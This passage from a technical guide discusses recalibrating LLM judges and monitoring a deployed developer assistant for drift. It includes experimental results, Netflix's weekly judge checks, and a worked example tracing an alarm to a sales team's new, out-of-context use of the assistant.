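| Rewrite the rubric | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Rewrite the instructions, then choose examples | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Add rules and examples, then rewrite the rubric | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

All three methods ended up at least 25% better than the original prompt, but none fully recovered its earlier accuracy. Just after the change, the rewritten rubric was 12% worse than the original prompt, probably because it fitted the old cases too closely.

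Recalibration can also increase error for a while. On another type of stream, the rewritten rubric's error was 1.10 just after the change and 1.33 after the next recalibration, about twice the original prompt's error. This may be partly because the software chose between candidate rubrics using only items from before the change. It makes sense to test a new prompt on recent labels as well as old ones.

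The timing of recalibration also mattered. By default, the software recalibrated at six fixed points, and the first one after the change was at item 265. Kleinkop and colleagues also tried recalibrating whenever the average error over the latest 20 rated items reached 0.4. This reduced the overall error from 0.53 to 0.47 for rubric rewriting and from 0.59 to 0.49 for instruction rewriting, but the software had to recalibrate more often. No method was best for both judges.

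The experiment used one dataset, with three runs per condition. The software received a human score for every item immediately, whereas an operator who labels 100 prompts a month would need about six days to collect 20 labels. The experiment also measured problematic behaviour rather than intended context. Still, it shows that new human labels can correct a judge whose anchors would not have revealed a problem.

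An operator should find the cause of an alarm before recalibrating, because a new judge prompt can shift the scores too.

### Regular checks

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix checks its judges against new human labels every week. The judges assess short texts that explain why a viewer might like a film or series. At least three people label each of about 300 explanations. An alert follows if the judge's rate of agreement with the majority is more than two standard deviations below the average person's, with the standard deviation calculated from the people's own results. Netflix applies this test separately to new titles, where the judge is most likely to encounter unfamiliar cases.

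The judge passed every check during a five-week trial, so the trial never tested the automatic response to an alert. Reading the sample still revealed recurring problems that the agreement figures did not show, such as comparisons between stand-up comedians from very different cultures.

Kong and colleagues also treat a lasting fall in the share of explanations that pass on the first attempt as a sign that the model writing them has got worse. The share would also fall if the judge became stricter, so this inference is safe only if the judge has passed its own check.

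For the developer assistant, four checks would cover the main causes:

| Check | When | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a log of changes to the assistant, judge, software and user access | Every change | Known changes that coincide with an alarm | A supplier's unannounced update |
| Score the anchors again | Weekly, and after every known change to the judge | A changed judge | Errors on new kinds of prompt |
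| Send the assistant a fixed set of prompts | Weekly, and after every known change to the assistant | A changed model or new instructions | Faults that affect only some users or long conversations |
| Have people label new prompts and answers | Monthly, and after an alarm | New uses, and the judge's errors on them | Rare uses |

Scoring 200 anchors would cost about 16 cents at the example prices in the previous section. A judge that has not changed can still be wrong about new prompts, and this can be detected only with the human labels.

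### Working through one alarm

Suppose the developer assistant's prompt chart raises the CUSUM alarm from the previous section, where six days of scores implied an out-of-context share of about 4.3%.

The operator first confirms that the software has read every score correctly, then looks at the log. The total began to rise on the day the sales team gained access to the assistant. The log lists no change to the assistant or the judge, but a supplier might have changed either one without notice. The operator therefore scores the anchors again and finds no change in their average, order or spread. The assistant also gives the same kinds of answers to the fixed prompts as before.

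Next, the operator splits the six days of scores by department. The sales team sent 60 of the 1,200 scored prompts, with an average of 0.485. Everyone else's average is still at the baseline of 0.835. This points to a change in use, but the judge has never been tested on a sales team's prompts, so two people label all 60 of them and 140 of the others. Only 3 of the 140 are out of context, in line with the baseline. The sales prompts are very different:

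| Sales team's prompts | Number | Label | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales letters | 27 | Out of context | 0.10 |
| Emails explaining a software fault to a customer | 15 | Out of context | 0.74 |
| Database questions | 18 | In context | 0.85 |

The alarm has two causes. The sales team really is using the assistant for something new, and the judge is wrong about the emails, presumably because they contain many technical words. In all, 70% of the sales team's prompts are out of context, so the share for the whole assistant is about 5.4%, not 4.3%. The answer chart has also fallen, because the assistant has been writing the letters and emails.

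The operator can correct the judge's instructions for these emails, but still has to decide what to do about the new use. The operator could, for example, withdraw the sales team's access or instruct the assistant to decline such requests. If access ends, the scores on both charts should recover within days. If the assistant only declines, the answer scores should recover first, while the prompt scores stay low until people stop asking.

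The other option is to reassess the intended context and perhaps widen it. Letters to customers carry risks that the original assessment didn't cover. The assistant might promise a refund, misstate a contract or reveal another customer's details. Someone would have to assess these risks and test the assistant on such letters before adding letters to the statement. Changing the statement just to stop the alarm would make the chart look normal without providing any evidence that the new use is safe.

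The person responsible for how the company uses the assistant decides whether to change the statement. A context score isn't enough to decide this, because it only measures how well prompts fit the current statement. That person also has to consider how useful the letters are, how serious a mistake would be, and whether a separate writing tool would suit the sales team better.

If the company widens the intended context, it has to recheck the judge. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they were unlikely to change their evaluations when given a definition of safety that differed from their own. A context judge might similarly keep flagging sales letters after the statement allows them. The operator would need to relabel the affected anchors, add some of the sales team's prompts to the set, and measure a new baseline before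 switching the alarm back on.
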